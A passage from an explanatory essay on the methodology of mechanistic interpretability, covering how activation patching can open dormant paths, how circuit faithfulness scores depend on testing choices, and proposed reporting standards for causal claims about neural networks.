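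The proof fails if translations must be linear. In one Pythia model, linear translations came close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training, and their success roughly tracked the model's own performance. But this requirement assumes that networks represent information linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. The requirement also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear translations can connect causally unrelated features so that these features imitate a step in the algorithm. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

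Testing the translation on new cases is a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on one set of names and tested it on another, it mostly failed, because it had in effect memorised the names it was trained on.

### A path that patching opens

Even a simple patch can produce a convincing result for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how, using a network that outputs its input unchanged and has three hidden units. Unit 1 receives the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 is always zero, but has an output weight of 2. Unit 3 receives the input and passes it to the output. For an input of 3, the units hold $(3,0,3)$ and the output is $2\times0+3=3$.

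Suppose a researcher suspects that the direction halfway between units 1 and 2 carries the input, and patches that direction from a run with an input of 7. The patch moves both units by the same amount, which gives $(5,2,3)$, and the output becomes $2\times2+3=7$. This is the result the researcher predicted, although the network normally sends nothing along that direction to its output. The patch created a new path by transferring variation from unit 1, which doesn't affect the output, to unit 2, which does but normally never varies.

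In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer compresses 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in those activations have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode whether Mary or John came first. Patching it removed 46.7 per cent of the model's preference for the right name. Patching the whole layer should have done at least as much, but it slightly strengthened the preference. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect anything later, the effect of patching it fell to 13.5 per cent. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with its effect falling only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent.

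The same effect can explain why fact edits work in layers where tracing doesn't find the fact, since an edit may activate a dormant path and leave the original one unchanged.

### Scores that depend on the test

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how much of the model's behaviour survives when they switch off everything else. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that go into this:

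- whether to work with whole heads and layers or smaller units
- whether to cut components or the connections between them
- what to put in place of the missing activations
- whether to do so at every token or only some
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on the rest of the network

Well-known studies have replaced activations with different values. Wang and colleagues used average activations at particular tokens, while a later study of how a model completes code documentation used activations from other prompts.

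These choices can greatly change the result. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection from a circuit's components, the more common practice, raised the circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections in the circuit. In Yavuz's experiment on capitals, the same 12 neurons looked important or irrelevant depending on whether their replacement values were zeros or came from other questions. A faithfulness score by itself therefore fails the test of independence, much as the word "memorised" does when no procedure is specified.

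### Why several explanations may be tolerable

One response is that a network can have several true descriptions. The bag of heuristics and the clock that researchers found in GPT-J may describe the same neurons at different levels. Classical mechanics likewise has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions. This is a good reply to some apparent conflicts, but Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations at the same level and with the same purpose, and the two readings of neuron 1 disagree about what that neuron represents.

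Another response is to ask only that an explanation give people control. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) compares Sutter and colleagues' proof with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. The paper treats the proof as less of a problem than one might expect, since even an absurdly complicated translation would, in principle, tell someone how to make the network behave as the algorithm does. Defenders of the method that Makelov and colleagues criticised similarly replied that its results still allow prediction and control.

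That is enough to steer a model, but not to determine whether it remembered 95 or computed it, because a patch can activate a path that played no part in the original answer.

Predictions about new interventions can do more to rank explanations. In the XOR example, suppose the rest of the network outputs 1 whenever neuron 1 is above 0 and neuron 2 is below 3. We run the network on the inputs 1, 0 and copy in neuron 1's activation from a run on 0, 1, which changes it from 2 to 1. If neuron 1 represents "at least one input is 1", the output should stay at 1. If it encodes the first input, the network should behave as if both inputs were 0 and output 0. The output stays at 1, so the second reading is wrong, even though it fitted every normal run.

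Biderman and colleagues want the field to work more like this. Their example is Darwin, who saw an orchid with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted that a moth with an equally long tongue must exist. Naturalists found it some four decades later. Testing predictions can't always single out one explanation, since all 159 of Méloux and colleagues' matches had passed every intervention in their test. But it often doesn't need to. If every surviving explanation has the model using the same machinery for 36 + 59 and 46 + 29, the model is computing both sums, whichever circuit describes it best.

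### Proposed standards

In 2025 and 2026 several groups proposed rules for what researchers should have to show. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked 10 papers that made causal claims about networks. None had a section on the assumptions needed to single out the claimed cause, and Lin and Liu found the same gap in a second check of 30 papers. Many treated a good faithfulness score as enough to single out the cause, which Lin and Liu say it is not. They want authors to say whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain what would change if an assumption failed.

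*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that explanations should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and that none of four common families of methods, including probing and sparse autoencoders, yet meets all three conditions. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes that laboratories state every claim in the same terms (components, connections, interventions and numerical results) so that others can recompute the scores. It would also require claims to hold on unfamiliar inputs.

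Barez and colleagues propose the most detailed scheme. Researchers would report whether a method's importance scores match the effects of real interventions, how much of the behaviour an explanation covers, and whether the parts it includes are necessary, sufficient and specific. They would also report whether people can use the explanation, and whether it holds when random seeds, settings and wording change. Stability is a serious concern because just paraphrasing the prompts can change the circuit that a search finds (*Certified Circuits*, 2026). Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the pass marks may be arbitrary and that the full set of tests may require too many resources for large studies.

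A stable result can still be wrong. In the model with two paths to 95, the test of necessity would wrongly rule out the stored answer under every seed and every wording. Lin and Liu's rule would be more useful here. Before concluding that the model computes the sum, the researcher would have to state the assumption that no other path could have supplied the answer, and others could then look for such a path.
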